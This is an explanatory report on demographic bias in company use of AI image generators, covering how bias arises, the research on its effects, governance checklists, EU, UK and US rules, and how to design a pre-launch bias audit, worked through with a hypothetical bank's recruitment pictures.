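# Responsible-AI practice for companies that use image generators: what audits and checklists can and cannot establish

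## How a company's image tool makes a picture and where bias enters

An image generator is software that produces a picture from a written description. Companies use image generators for advertising, recruitment pages, training material and features of their own products. Each generator is built around an image model, a trained network that turns text into a picture. Most companies use the model as part of an image system, which adds software that rewrites the request, filters that block some content, and settings. The organisation that builds and supplies the model or the system is the vendor, and the company that uses it in its own work is the deployer.

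The prompt a user types leaves out most of what a picture has to show. "A manager" doesn't specify sex, age or skin colour, so the system must fill them in from patterns in its training data. Over thousands of pictures, the results can lean heavily one way. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, generated 10,000 headshots of a manager with Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open image model. Their software labelled 4.85% of the headshots as women.

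Two studies from 2023 established the problem. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues prompted an early version of Stable Diffusion with occupations, without mentioning gender or race. According to a summary in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025), 99% of the software developers in the pictures were white and all the flight attendants were women. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni and colleagues compared the gender mix in generated pictures with real-world proportions. Later models show the same pattern. For *T2IBias* (2025), Sufian, Distante and colleagues had nine people label 5,000 pictures from five open models. Women made up 3% of the chief executives generated by FLUX.1-dev and none of those generated by Kandinsky 3.0 or Qwen-Image.

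Suppose a bank makes 50,000 pictures of people a year for its adverts and recruitment pages. It pays a vendor for access to an image system, and its marketing and recruitment staff write the prompts. The bank is responsible for the pictures but only partly controls how they are made, which is a common position for a company to be in.

### Kinds of biased output

"Bias" covers several different faults, and a set of pictures can have one without another. The division below stays close to the one that *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out for audits of gender bias, but it lists refusals separately.

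Demographic skew is the gap between the mix of people in the pictures and a stated reference mix chosen for comparison. Women make up 4.85% of the managers pictured, about 45 percentage points short of an equal share. The gap would be different if measured against the bank's own workforce, so choosing the reference mix is part of designing an audit.

Stereotyping ties a group to roles, settings, objects or looks that the prompt did not specify. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) found that generated women had stronger smiles and more tilted heads than generated men, and that their faces were less prominent in the frame. The size of these differences varied between AI platforms. A bank could show as many women as men in its generated images and still have this problem in every one.

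Pictures of some groups are also worse, or follow the prompt less closely. Microsoft's 2023 paper *Understanding social biases through the text-to-image generation lens* describes tests of two early generators in which researchers added words such as "female" to prompts. The images mostly matched the added words, but were often less varied and of lower quality. Luna and colleagues give an example of a generator not following the prompt, in which a request for a woman doctor returns a female nurse.

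Unequal refusals occur when the system blocks requests or finished pictures involving one group more often than comparable ones involving another. A filter for sexual content might block "a woman checking her savings by the pool" but allow the same request about a man. Anyone who counts only the pictures that users receive will miss these refusals.

The last kind of bias is demeaning or sexualised depiction, such as female game characters who wear less than the male ones. A bank is more likely to encounter demeaning depictions than sexualised ones, for instance when it illustrates a fraud warning. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for "a criminal", most of the pictures showed Black people.

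### One request, from prompt to publication

A recruiter at the bank types "a branch manager greeting a customer". The bank controls every word of this prompt, but bias can enter even when no word mentions a group. Weinmann and colleagues got fewer women than men for "competent person", but more women than men for "person" and "warm person". A house style that calls for competent managers and warm cashiers could therefore skew managers toward men and cashiers toward women. The prompt also asks for two people, so if every manager is a man and every customer a woman, a simple headcount will show equal numbers of men and women.

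A language model then rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it, a step called prompt revision. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, describes this step as automatic and explains that the deployer can read the new text in the `revised_prompt` field. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a newer system with a "thinking mode" that can also search the web and reason from a basic prompt to a finished image. Revision can add stereotypes. For example, it might turn the recruiter's six words into a paragraph about a silver-haired man in a navy suit, and the image model would then draw him because the revised prompt describes him. Revision can also remove a skew. AlDahoul and colleagues used GPT-4 to detect prompts that left gender or race open and insert a randomly chosen one, which brought women to 50% of managers. With a bought-in system, the vendor normally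 writes the standing instructions for this step, known as the system prompt. The bank can record the revised text if the vendor makes it available.

The image model then draws the picture, using associations it learned in training, which the vendor controls. *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* looked for gender bias at three points in Stable Diffusion: the training data, CLIP (a separate model that links words to images), and the finished pictures. CLIP associated male-appearing people more closely with science, engineering and career, and female-appearing people more closely with the arts, caregiving and family.

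An image generator's output can show a different mix of people from its training data. AlDahoul and colleagues compared the two for Stable Diffusion XL. Men and women appeared in equal numbers among 88,714 faces from a data set used to train Stable Diffusion, but 65% of the pictures generated for "a photo of a person" showed men. The share of White people was 63% in the data and 47% in the output. The sample was not sorted by occupation, so it can't show how far the figure for managers reflects the managers in the data. Still, a vendor's assurance that its training data are balanced would not establish that the bank's pictures will be balanced.

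The bank can influence this mainly through its choice of model, which makes a considerable difference. In tests by Sufian and colleagues, between 95% and 99% of the people Qwen-Image generated were East Asian in every profession except politician. Given the same prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated mostly White people but still had the widest racial spread of the five models tested.

The vendor runs safety filters around the image model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a check that can refuse the request before generation starts and a monitor that can block the text and images going in. The same monitor also checks the finished picture. Any of these steps can introduce unequal refusals, and the recruiter sees only a picture or a refusal. The card reports that 1.09% of prompts written to provoke forbidden content ended with an unsafe picture on the user's screen for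 one of the two models tested, and 1.41% for the other. Those tests cover sexual content, hate, violence, politics and similar categories. None of them measures demographic skew or compares refusal rates between groups, so the low percentages have little bearing on the bank's problem.

The recruiter at the bank then chooses which picture to use. OpenAI's interface returns one picture per request unless the deployer asks for more. Suppose the recruiter gets four, each with a 4.85% chance of showing a woman, which was Stable Diffusion XL's rate for managers. In 82% of requests, all four will show a man, so the recruiter will have no picture of a woman to choose. Now suppose the vendor removes the skew, so that each picture is equally likely to show a man or a woman. A recruiter who picks a picture of a man whenever the four include one will still publish a man 94% of the time.

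That recruiter is an extreme case, but the pictures people are shown do influence which ones they choose. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five experiments with 2,994 American adults, who were more likely to choose a stereotyped picture when the set they were shown contained more such pictures. Skew in what the vendor's tool produces can therefore compound with the habits of the bank's staff.

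The bank also decides how to publish the picture. Staff crop it, write a caption, and place it on a page that ten people visit or in a campaign that reaches a million. They may put pictures of women managers on the diversity page and pictures of men everywhere else, which no test of the image system could reveal.

### Whether such pictures affect viewers

A skewed set of pictures does not by itself show that anyone was harmed, and Luna and colleagues treat harm as a hypothesis to examine in each setting. In a 2025 *Scientific Reports* paper, AlDahoul and colleagues tested one possible effect in four survey experiments. They recruited participants online in the United States. Each participant looked at six generated pictures, answered a few questions about each, and then estimated a percentage.

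In the experiment on gender, the pictures showed accountants, mathematicians or tailors. One set, made by Stable Diffusion XL, showed six men, and the other, made by a version the researchers had retrained, showed three men and three women. Participants then estimated what percentage of people in that job in the United States are men. The researchers told some participants that an AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. For comparison, 135 people answered without seeing any pictures. The remaining experiments used the same design to ask about the White share of chefs, dietitians or journalists, beards among Middle Eastern men, and head coverings among Middle Eastern women.

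In all four experiments, people who saw the varied pictures gave lower estimates than people who saw none. The uniform pictures raised estimates in three of the experiments. In the fourth, which asked about the White share of a profession, the change was not statistically significant. Participants' answers did not differ significantly according to what they were told about who made the pictures, so the bank has little reason to expect an "AI-generated" label on an advert to cancel the effect.

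The researchers count a lower estimate as a reduction in bias, but this is correct only where people's estimates started too high. The design also makes an effect more likely to appear, because participants answered a question about a job immediately after seeing six pictures of it.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, by Glickman and Sharot, describes an experiment closer to the bank's business. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results were White men. In the United States, 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race. Participants repeatedly saw six real faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the generated headshots, three at a time for a second and a half, and did the task again.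 They chose White men 32% of the time before seeing the headshots and 38% afterward. In a comparison group that viewed abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%. How long the shift lasts is unknown.

Sim and colleagues found less of an effect in three studies with 1,881 people in total. They measured how quickly participants paired men, compared with women, with words for brilliance, a standard way to detect associations that people may not report. Stereotyped pictures of occupations did not strengthen the association compared with pictures of neutral objects. Pictures that reversed the stereotype weakened the association, while pictures with an even split of men and women had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that a short exposure may not be enough to change an association that is already strong.

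These results can all be right because they concern different outcomes. Seeing a few pictures can change what people say about who does a job, at least for the next few minutes. A bank therefore has good reason to care who appears on its recruitment pages, but it would overstate the evidence by claiming that balanced adverts make its customers less prejudiced.

### Three claims that need different evidence

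If the bank set up a programme to deal with all this, and a year later its annual report called the programme a success, that could mean any of three things.

It could mean that staff followed a procedure by completing the checklist, running the tests on schedule and obtaining the signatures. Dated records can prove this even if the tests came out badly and nobody acted on the results.

It could mean that a test gave a certain result. Say the bank generated 400 pictures from its branch-manager prompt in March, and a labeller (the person or software that records what each picture shows) counted 196 women managers, or 49%. If the labels are accurate, that result applies to one prompt, one version of the image system and one month, and only to pictures straight from the system, before anyone at the bank had chosen among them. If the recruiter from the earlier example chose which pictures to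 use, the bank could truthfully report 49% women while 94% of the branch managers on its website were men.

Or it could mean that the pictures people see are less biased than before. To show that, the bank has to examine the pictures it published in both periods, using the same labels and the same reference mix. It has to name the kind of bias, since skew can fall while the smiles and tilted heads remain. It should also weight each picture by its number of views. If the bank publishes 1,000 pictures of managers, half of them women, but ten campaign pictures of men get nine-tenths of all views, then at least nine-tenths of views are of men.

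Even if the published pictures really improved, the programme might not be the cause, because the vendor may have released a new model in June.

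## What governance checklists ask for and what a completed one shows

A company setting up a responsible-AI programme usually begins with a governance checklist, a list of organisational steps to complete and record. Few companies write one from scratch, because trade bodies, standards organisations and governments publish plenty of material to copy. A bank that advertises in London and Dublin could collect five such documents before it generates any pictures. All five cover who approves a tool and who is responsible for it. They cover bias in pictures much less, and none sets a limit on how far the mix of people shown may depart from a reference mix before the company must act.

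### Guides from the advertising industry

Among the advertising guides, the Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) covers bias most fully. The UK trade body's members wrote this voluntary guide under a joint government and industry taskforce. Under the third of its eight principles, on bias and fairness, companies should assess a system for discriminatory outcomes before deployment, test it across demographic groups, monitor it afterwards and correct any bias they find.

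An annex to the guide grades the steps as minimum, better or best. For bias, the minimum is to comply with the Equality Act 2010, protect sensitive personal data and carry out "basic bias checks before deployment". Bias audits of models and data sets come under "better", and published fairness assessments under "best". The guide doesn't specify the number of pictures, the prompts, the reference mix or the pass mark for a basic check. Most deployers also can't carry out some of the "best" steps, such as training models on representative data, which is the vendor's job.

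The guide also matches the amount of review to the risk. AI-generated content in financial services is high risk and requires senior approval, and it could also need several stages of expert review before publication. General creative work without real people's likenesses is minimal risk and needs only automated screening and periodic audits. An invented couple in a mortgage advert fits both descriptions. The choice of category greatly affects the workload, since two one-minute reviews of each of the bank's 50,000 pictures would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

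ISBA, which represents UK advertisers, published its own guide in February, *The Marketer's Framework for AI-Enabled Content Creation* (2026). It ends with a checklist of 32 questions on matters such as risk tolerance, legal liability, disclosure and the choice of technology. None of the questions mentions bias or stereotyping, and the bank could answer them all without looking at any images. For companies that have no governance framework yet, the checklist refers to a separate set of 12 principles.

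The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) maintains an advertising code that many national regulators build on. ICC's *Responsible AI in marketing* (2026) applies the code to AI and adds two checklists, one for organisations choosing tools and one for marketers running campaigns. Neither checklist explicitly mentions bias. The closest question is whether the marketer has anticipated "any cultural or local sensitivities", although the second checklist also refers marketers to the general code, which does cover discrimination. ICC is firmer about responsibility, saying that marketers answer for what their AI tools produce and can't pass that responsibility to a supplier. Companies that sell the tools owe marketers "reasonable transparency", which gives the bank grounds to ask its vendor for test results but doesn't settle how much the vendor must hand over.

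### The NIST framework and the ISO standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework applies to AI of every kind and organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results.

NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 supplement, comes closer to addressing the bank's problem than any of the advertising checklists. It lists harmful bias among twelve risks and gives the example of image generators that show too few women and racial minorities when asked for chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges. Its suggested tests include very short prompts such as "leader", which don't specify what the person looks like. It sets no pass mark, and a company can follow the framework and still choose which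 suggestions to adopt.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, differs from the other four because a company can obtain a certificate for it. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its AI systems could affect people, choose controls, audit itself and have senior management review the results. An independent certification body then examines documents, interviews staff and samples records. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly follow-up visits.

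A certificate shows that the management system met the standard within the scope printed on the certificate, but it doesn't cover the content of any picture. Suppose the bank's procedure requires a yearly count of women among the managers in its generated pictures. Staff do the count, find that 5% are women and record the result, and a director accepts the risk with written reasons. The bank could in principle keep its certificate, because it followed its procedure. A vendor's certificate establishes even less about the bank's pictures, since it covers the vendor's management and may not include the image product. It is reasonable evidence that someone at the vendor handles complaints and records changes, but the bank should ask for the scope statement before giving it more weight than that.

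### What the law requires

For ordinary image use, the EU's AI Act mainly requires disclosure. A deployer that publishes a "deep fake" must tell viewers that AI made or altered it. In guidelines finalised on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) applies the term to more than fake pictures of real people. A picture of someone who could plausibly exist can also qualify if it would falsely appear authentic or truthful to the people likely to see it. Photographic realism makes this more likely, but context and audience also count.

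A realistic picture of invented "colleagues" on the Dublin recruitment page is therefore likely to fall under the duty, since applicants may well assume these people work at the bank. A cartoon of a branch manager probably falls outside it. Works that are obviously creative are subject to a lighter form of the duty, but the Commission's examples exclude a teleshopping-style video in which invented consumers promote a product from this lighter treatment.

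The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Vendors must separately embed a machine-readable mark in the files, but viewers can't see it, so the bank can't rely on it.

None of this limits demographic skew. The bank could label all 50,000 pictures perfectly and still show a man as the manager in every one. The experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that the labels wouldn't necessarily weaken the pictures' influence either. The Commission states that a label doesn't make unlawful content lawful.

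The Act's heavier duties depend on what a system is for. One high-risk category covers recruitment, including systems intended "to place targeted job advertisements" (Simmons & Simmons, *EU AIA draft guidelines on high-risk*, 2026). ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* describes these as tools that determine which users see a vacancy. Generating a picture for a careers page doesn't determine who sees a vacancy. If the bank connected its image system to software that chose who saw which vacancy, the targeting software would be high-risk.

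Deployers of high-risk systems will have to arrange human oversight and keep logs, and vendors will have to examine their training data for bias. A July amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Even then, they would mostly concern who receives the advert, and would have much less to do with who appears in it.

Measuring bias can raise legal questions. If the bank used gender-labelling software on photographs of its staff to work out a reference mix, the Act would require the bank to tell them. Generated faces don't belong to real people, so labelling them should not trigger that duty. The July amendment also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect some kinds of bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could help a bank that wants to use sensitive staff records, but its lawyers would have to check that its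 purpose qualifies.

Britain's Equality Act prohibits the bank from discriminating against job applicants and customers, but it does not prescribe a mix of people for pictures. A careers page that showed only men could still become evidence in a claim if other facts suggested that the bank preferred male applicants.

UK advertising rules apply to images more directly. They prohibit gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence, and the Advertising Standards Authority enforces them. Osborne Clarke's *Shelf awareness* reports a recent ruling in which the regulator found a harmful gender stereotype in a DIY advert. But the regulator assesses individual adverts, and demographic skew often shows up only across many. If 950 of a thousand pictures of branch managers show men, the skew may never draw a complaint, because each picture is unobjectionable on its own.

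### US rules on diversity interventions

US federal purchasing policy treats some efforts to diversify pictures as a defect. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which directs agencies to buy a large language model only if it follows two principles. The model must be truthful when users seek facts, and its developers must not intentionally encode "partisan or ideological judgments" in the output unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

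The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideological dogma that includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". One of its examples, evidently Google's Gemini in 2024, is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders.

The order applies only to federal purchases of language models, so it doesn't restrict which image system a private bank uses. Later guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), addresses image tools. Agencies buying them should use the guidance "where practicable" to decide what documents to request, which can include system prompts, the methods and results of bias evaluations, and any changes the vendor made to satisfy another government's rules. Agencies must also ask about language models built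 into other products, which arguably include the model that revises prompts inside an image system. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

Contract language has softened since then. In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted a standard clause for language models. The June draft dropped the March draft's mention of DEI as an example of prohibited dogma (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

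The final version of the GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and requires "reasonable efforts" toward factual, objective answers, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The clause does not cover contractors' purely internal use of language models, the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

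"Bias" often means something different in these documents. The budget office's example of a bias evaluation compares a model's responses to paired prompts on political topics. A vendor could pass such an evaluation and truthfully tell the bank that its system had passed a government bias test, even if the vendor had never counted the women in a set of generated pictures.

### When two rules pull in different directions

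Suppose the bank's vendor also sells to a US agency. The bank finds that women make up only 5% of the managers in its generated images and, following the Advertising Association's guide, asks for a correction. The vendor's easiest fix is a hidden instruction that varies gender and race when a prompt doesn't specify them. That instruction could count against the vendor when it sells to the agency, because the order describes manipulation of representation as an ideological distortion. If the vendor wants to maintain only one product, it might remove the instruction for all customers. The skew in the bank's images would then return even though the bank had changed nothing.

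This conflict has a workable solution, because the US order applies mainly to judgments that users didn't request and can't see, and vendors can comply by disclosing the system prompt. The vendor could offer the variation as a visible setting that each customer switches on or off, or the bank could ask for women and men in its own prompts. Either way, the bank also gets a record of what it did. The bank shouldn't depend on a correction that the vendor hasn't documented and can withdraw without notice.

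Disclosure guidance can also conflict, as when the bank wants to run one mortgage advert, with a realistic invented couple, in both London and Dublin. ICC advises that many pictures of generic invented people need no disclosure, and ISBA notes that no UK regulation expressly requires it. Under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, the Dublin version probably needs a label. A checklist entry reading "disclosure considered, none needed" could therefore be correct for London but wrong for Dublin. Labelling both versions would satisfy every rule, although ISBA warns that too much disclosure can be counterproductive.

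### Three kinds of checklist item

The items on a checklist establish different things, so a long checklist looks more informative than it is. Some items show that a document exists, others show that a person made a decision, and only a few show that someone measured a property of the output.

| What the item establishes | Example | Evidence that completes it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
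| A document exists | ICC: document the limitations of approved tools | A dated file | Nobody who writes prompts has read it |
| A person decided | ISBA: decide where a human should be involved for quality control | A name and a recorded decision | The person had no evidence about the pictures |
| An output property was measured | Advertising Association: test outputs across diverse demographic groups | Prompts, pictures, labels and counts | Staff published a different mix from the one tested |

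The quickest way to sort a checklist item is to ask what evidence would complete it. "Basic bias checks" is too vague because almost anything would count. One company might file a memo stating that the vendor takes fairness seriously. At another, a manager might look through a dozen pictures and decide they seem fine. A third might label several hundred pictures. All three could tick the same box, and an outsider who saw only the tick couldn't tell what each company had done.

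Documents and decisions still matter, since a measurement achieves little if nobody has the authority to act on it. But they can't replace measurement. If a bank completes 38 of 40 checklist items and leaves blank the only two that involve counting pictures, the checklist is 95% complete but provides no information about bias.

### Rewriting "assess the tool for bias"

The bank can turn a vague item into a useful one by stating the use, the prompts, the standard, the threshold, the owner and the date. For pictures of managers on its recruitment pages, "assess the tool for bias" might become:

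> By 1 March, the head of recruitment marketing will test the image system's pictures of managers for recruitment pages. The test uses 20 pictures from each of 20 prompts that recruiters wrote last quarter without stating a gender. The standard is equal numbers of women and men. The system passes if women are between 45% and 55% of the 400 managers pictured, and if every prompt produces at least four women and four men. If it fails, recruiters stop using it for pictures of managers until the owner has approved a correction and repeated the test. The owner also repeats the test within ten working days of any model change.

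Naming the use limits the result to that use, so the marketing team can't cite a pass for pictures of managers on recruitment pages to cover pictures of customers in loan adverts. Taking the test prompts from recruiters' own requests avoids testing with tidy prompts that no recruiter would use.

The bank has to choose the standard itself, because measurement can't determine which one is right. If 30% of its real managers are women, it could have the images match that share, or show equal numbers of men and women to reflect what it hopes to become. Both are defensible, and applicants might reasonably object to either. The bank should decide before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick whichever standard the system met.

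The threshold has two parts because the overall average can be balanced even when individual prompts are not. If ten prompts produced only men and the other ten only women, the total would be exactly 50%, but the system would fail the limit for each prompt. Even a system that was equally likely to draw a woman or a man every time would miss one of the two limits by chance in roughly 9% of tests, if each picture were independent of the others. The bank should therefore decide in advance what happens after a narrow miss, or staff may rerun the test until it passes.

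The owner must be someone who can stop recruiters from using the system. An analyst can run the test, but isn't the owner if acting on the result requires permission from three departments. The deadline needs a trigger as well as a date, since the vendor may replace the model a week after the test. Federal contractors under the GSA clause must report within seven days any material change that materially increases biased output, and the bank could ask its vendor for a similar promise.

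The new item is narrower than the old one. It covers apparent gender but not skin colour, age, unequal refusals or the tendency to draw women with bigger smiles. The bank needs a separate item for each of those it cares about. The new item is still an improvement because it is possible to fail it, which was not true of the original.

### The case for checklists and the case against

One use of a checklist is to remind staff, on a schedule, of questions they would otherwise forget. The people who chose the image system may have left by the time the vendor changes it, and a recruiter with a page due on Friday won't remember that last year's test covered only branch managers.

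Checklists also make someone responsible. At least three organisations may shape a picture: the vendor, the agency that designed the campaign and the bank. Each can assume that another has checked for stereotypes. ISBA's question about who is legally liable requires them to agree who is responsible before a complaint arrives. A bank that learns it is liable has a reason to demand test results, which may change the contract.

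The record can help the bank in a dispute. If a rejected applicant argues that the careers page showed a preference for men, dated files can establish what the bank tested, what it found and who decided to go ahead. Voluntary guides may matter here too. RPC expects the Advertising Association's guide to influence regulators' expectations (*The Advertising Association's 2026 GenAI guide*, 2026), so a bank that ignored it might have to explain why. But a file that shows 5% women in March, no action and the same result in September is worse for the bank than no file. That risk is a good reason to keep a record, because it gives managers an incentive to act on what they learn.

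However, checklists encourage teams to complete the easiest items first. The bank can write a policy in an afternoon, but a test takes longer and may produce an unwelcome result, so a team with a deadline will finish the policy first. If senior managers then see only the percentage of items completed, they will think the work on bias is nearly done when it may not have started.

A checklist also covers only the activity the company knows about. ISBA cites research in which 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. The figure is for AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how many people use them to make pictures. A recruiter who generates a picture on a personal account bypasses the approved system, so tests of that system don't cover the picture. The bank's records could be complete and accurate for the approved system but cover only some of the pictures on its website.

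The more serious objection is that a completed checklist can make people less curious. Once a tool is on the approved list, staff have a reason to stop looking closely at its images, and a manager who notices that every cashier in them is a young woman may assume someone has already considered it. Better wording doesn't entirely remove this risk, because even a well-specified test covers only the faults its designers thought of.

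On balance, the bank should keep its checklist, because without one, usually nobody remembers, takes responsibility for or records anything. It should report the results of the measured items separately from the rest and drop the overall completion score. A director who reads "women were 31% of the managers pictured, against a minimum of 45%" knows what went wrong and whom to contact about it.

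## Designing a bias audit before launch

A bias audit generates pictures from chosen prompts, labels them and compares the results with a stated standard. The company makes most of the decisions that determine the outcome before it generates any pictures. It has to name the use and the harm it fears, choose a reference mix, draw the prompts, fix the number of pictures and set the pass rule. It should follow that order because each step depends on the ones before it. It should also record the decisions with a date so that nobody can change the standard afterwards.

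### The use and the harm

The bank's rewritten checklist item already specifies one use, pictures of managers on its recruitment pages. The audit should cover only that use, because a skew that might discourage job applicants may hardly matter in a training slide about fraud.

Luna and colleagues designed a form for this step, the THUMB card, and presented it in 2026 at FAccT, a research conference on fairness in computing. The name stands for "Text-to-image Harms-informed Use-case-aligned Metrics of gender Bias". A card has five fields: the context, the scenario in which bias would appear, example pictures, the harms the auditor suspects, and the audit strategy. The researchers filled in three cards themselves, covering police sketches of suspects, public communication such as advertising, and educational or creative work. The bank's use is closest to public communication, and its card might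 read:

| Field | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Context | Realistic pictures of branch managers on the London and Dublin recruitment pages. People see them while deciding whether to apply. |
| Scenario | A recruiter types "a branch manager greeting a customer" and states no gender. The system makes the manager a man and the customer a woman. |
| Example pictures | Two from a trial run: a grey-haired man at a desk for "branch manager" and a smiling young woman at a counter for "cashier". |
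| Suspected harms | Women rarely appear as managers. Those who do appear look less senior. A request for a woman manager returns a cashier. Women who see the page are less likely to apply. |
| Audit strategy | Count apparent gender among the managers and compare it with the reference mix. Test separately whether requests for a woman manager produce one. Compare poses and settings in a second study. |

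The audit's design depends most on which harms the bank suspects, because different harms need different kinds of evidence. Counting is enough to show that women rarely appear. To find out whether the women look less senior, the bank needs labels for pose, clothing and setting. It could also use what Luna and colleagues call embedding similarity, in which software turns each picture into a list of numbers and measures how close two sets of pictures are. If pictures of "a manager" are much closer to pictures of "a male manager" than to those of "a female manager", the default is male in ways that a headcount may not capture. To find out whether women are less likely to apply, the bank would have to study applicants, because no test of pictures can show that.

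Requests that name a gender should be tested separately, because a system can also fail to follow them. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) described each scene in three ways, with a personal attribute left open, with the stereotyped attribute, and with its opposite. For scenes where the open version always produced the stereotype, the image model Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotyped attribute and 54% of requests for its opposite.

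Some harms are hard to detect in pictures. For disability, sexual orientation, nationality and social class, the labelling software used by Dai and colleagues failed to identify the attribute in more than 70% of pictures from open prompts. A bank that counted no stereotypes of disabled people in such pictures would therefore have learned very little about whether its image generator produces them.

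Each published card also lists a risk tier from the EU's AI Act, which is "limited risk" for public communication. That tier is based on the researchers' own reading of the Act, and no regulator has classified the bank's pictures that way. The Act imposes disclosure duties at that tier, but Luna and colleagues accept that it may not require extensive bias audits. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the whole framework in a working audit. The cards cover only gender, so the bank would have to write its own for age or skin colour. The bank should use the card to record its reasoning and leave the legal classification to its lawyers.

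### The reference mix

One common measure of demographic skew is the straight-line distance between the mix in the pictures and the reference mix:

distance = √[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …]

Here p is a group's share of the pictures, q is its share of the reference mix, and the sum runs over the groups. Suppose 80% of the managers in the bank's test pictures are men and 20% are women. Compared with equal shares, each group is off by 0.3, so the distance is √(0.09 + 0.09), or 0.42. Compared with a workforce in which 70% of managers are men, each group is off by 0.1 and the distance is 0.14. If the bank had set a limit of 0.2, the same pictures would fail when compared with equal shares but pass when compared with the workforce.

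The choice of formula affects how bad the gap looks. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, add up the squared differences but don't take the square root, which gives 0.18 and 0.02 for the same two comparisons. This makes one gap nine times the other instead of three times. Neither version shows the direction of the skew, since 80% women would also be 0.42 from equal shares. The bank should therefore report the plain percentages next to any score.

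*The Digital Mirror* (2025) shows how much the choice of standard matters in a bias audit. It compared two image generators' pictures of people at work with Finnish employment statistics, sorting the jobs into five bands by their real share of women. One generator, Ideogram, would pass a test of equal shares overall, because 53% of its 291 pictures showed women. It would also pass a test of whether its pictures match the workforce, because its share of women fell inside the right band every time. But it would fail a test of equal shares within each band, because women appeared in 98% of its pictures of the jobs with the highest share of women and 8% of its pictures of those with the lowest. The other generator, DALL·E 3, would fail all three tests. Women made up 3% of its pictures even for jobs that Finnish men and women do in roughly equal numbers.

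*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) reviewed papers from 2022 to 2025 and found that most did not justify their fairness standard, whether it was equal shares or a match with real statistics. The bank has at least four standards to choose from.

Equal shares is the easiest to explain. The prompt gave no reason to draw a man, so the system shouldn't draw men more often than women, and the bank needs no statistics to apply the rule. It works less well for attributes with many groups. Equal shares of six skin tones or five ethnic groups wouldn't match any population the bank serves, and each group's share would depend on the number of categories. Smith and colleagues also warn that a system can reach 50/50 and still serve one group badly, for instance by drawing women managers who all look 25.

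One argument for matching the workforce is honesty. An applicant who sees pictures in which half the managers are women, then joins a bank where 30% are, may feel misled. The objection is that the 30% is a result of past hiring, and repeating it in the pictures would lead new applicants to expect little change. The bank also has to decide which workforce to match: its own managers, British and Irish bank managers, or managers in general. Each would give a different gap. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated pictures with real gender shares in 75 professions. In stereotypically female jobs, the pictures showed 5.6 percentage points fewer men than US statistics but only 2.9 points fewer than global ones.

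Published benchmarks come with their own reference statistics, often from a country other than the company's. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses world population figures and US job statistics, which it describes as practical proxies and not universal targets. A vendor's good score on such a benchmark may show only that its images resemble the American workforce.

Matching the people in pictures to the audience suits adverts better than recruitment pages. If 52% of the people who see a mortgage advert are women, the bank can argue that its pictures of borrowers should reflect that. But the bank partly chose its audience, so if it has spent years advertising to men, matching that audience will produce more pictures of men.

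The bank could also use a company target, such as the 40% women managers it hopes to have by 2030. This ties the pictures to a commitment the board has already made, and somebody will notice if the bank drops it. But because a company sets its own target, it can choose one that its pictures already meet. With 20% women in the test, the distance from this target would be 0.28, compared with 0.45 from the audience mix.

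For pictures of managers on recruitment pages, equal shares seems the best target, provided that the bank publishes its real figures on the same page. Few people read a careers page as a census, and the pictures mainly show who could hold the job. The published figures largely answer the objection that equal shares would be dishonest. Someone else could reasonably choose a different target, which is why Nizam and Davis argue for declaring the target in advance and letting people contest it.

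Whichever reference mix the bank chooses, its categories must be ones a labeller can see. Labour statistics usually record race or ethnicity, which people report about themselves. Nizam and Davis label skin tone because it is visible, and point out that it doesn't correspond one to one with race or ethnicity. The bank therefore can't compare a count of medium skin tones with a census figure for "Asian". It would have to set a separate target for skin tone, and probably defend it without official figures.

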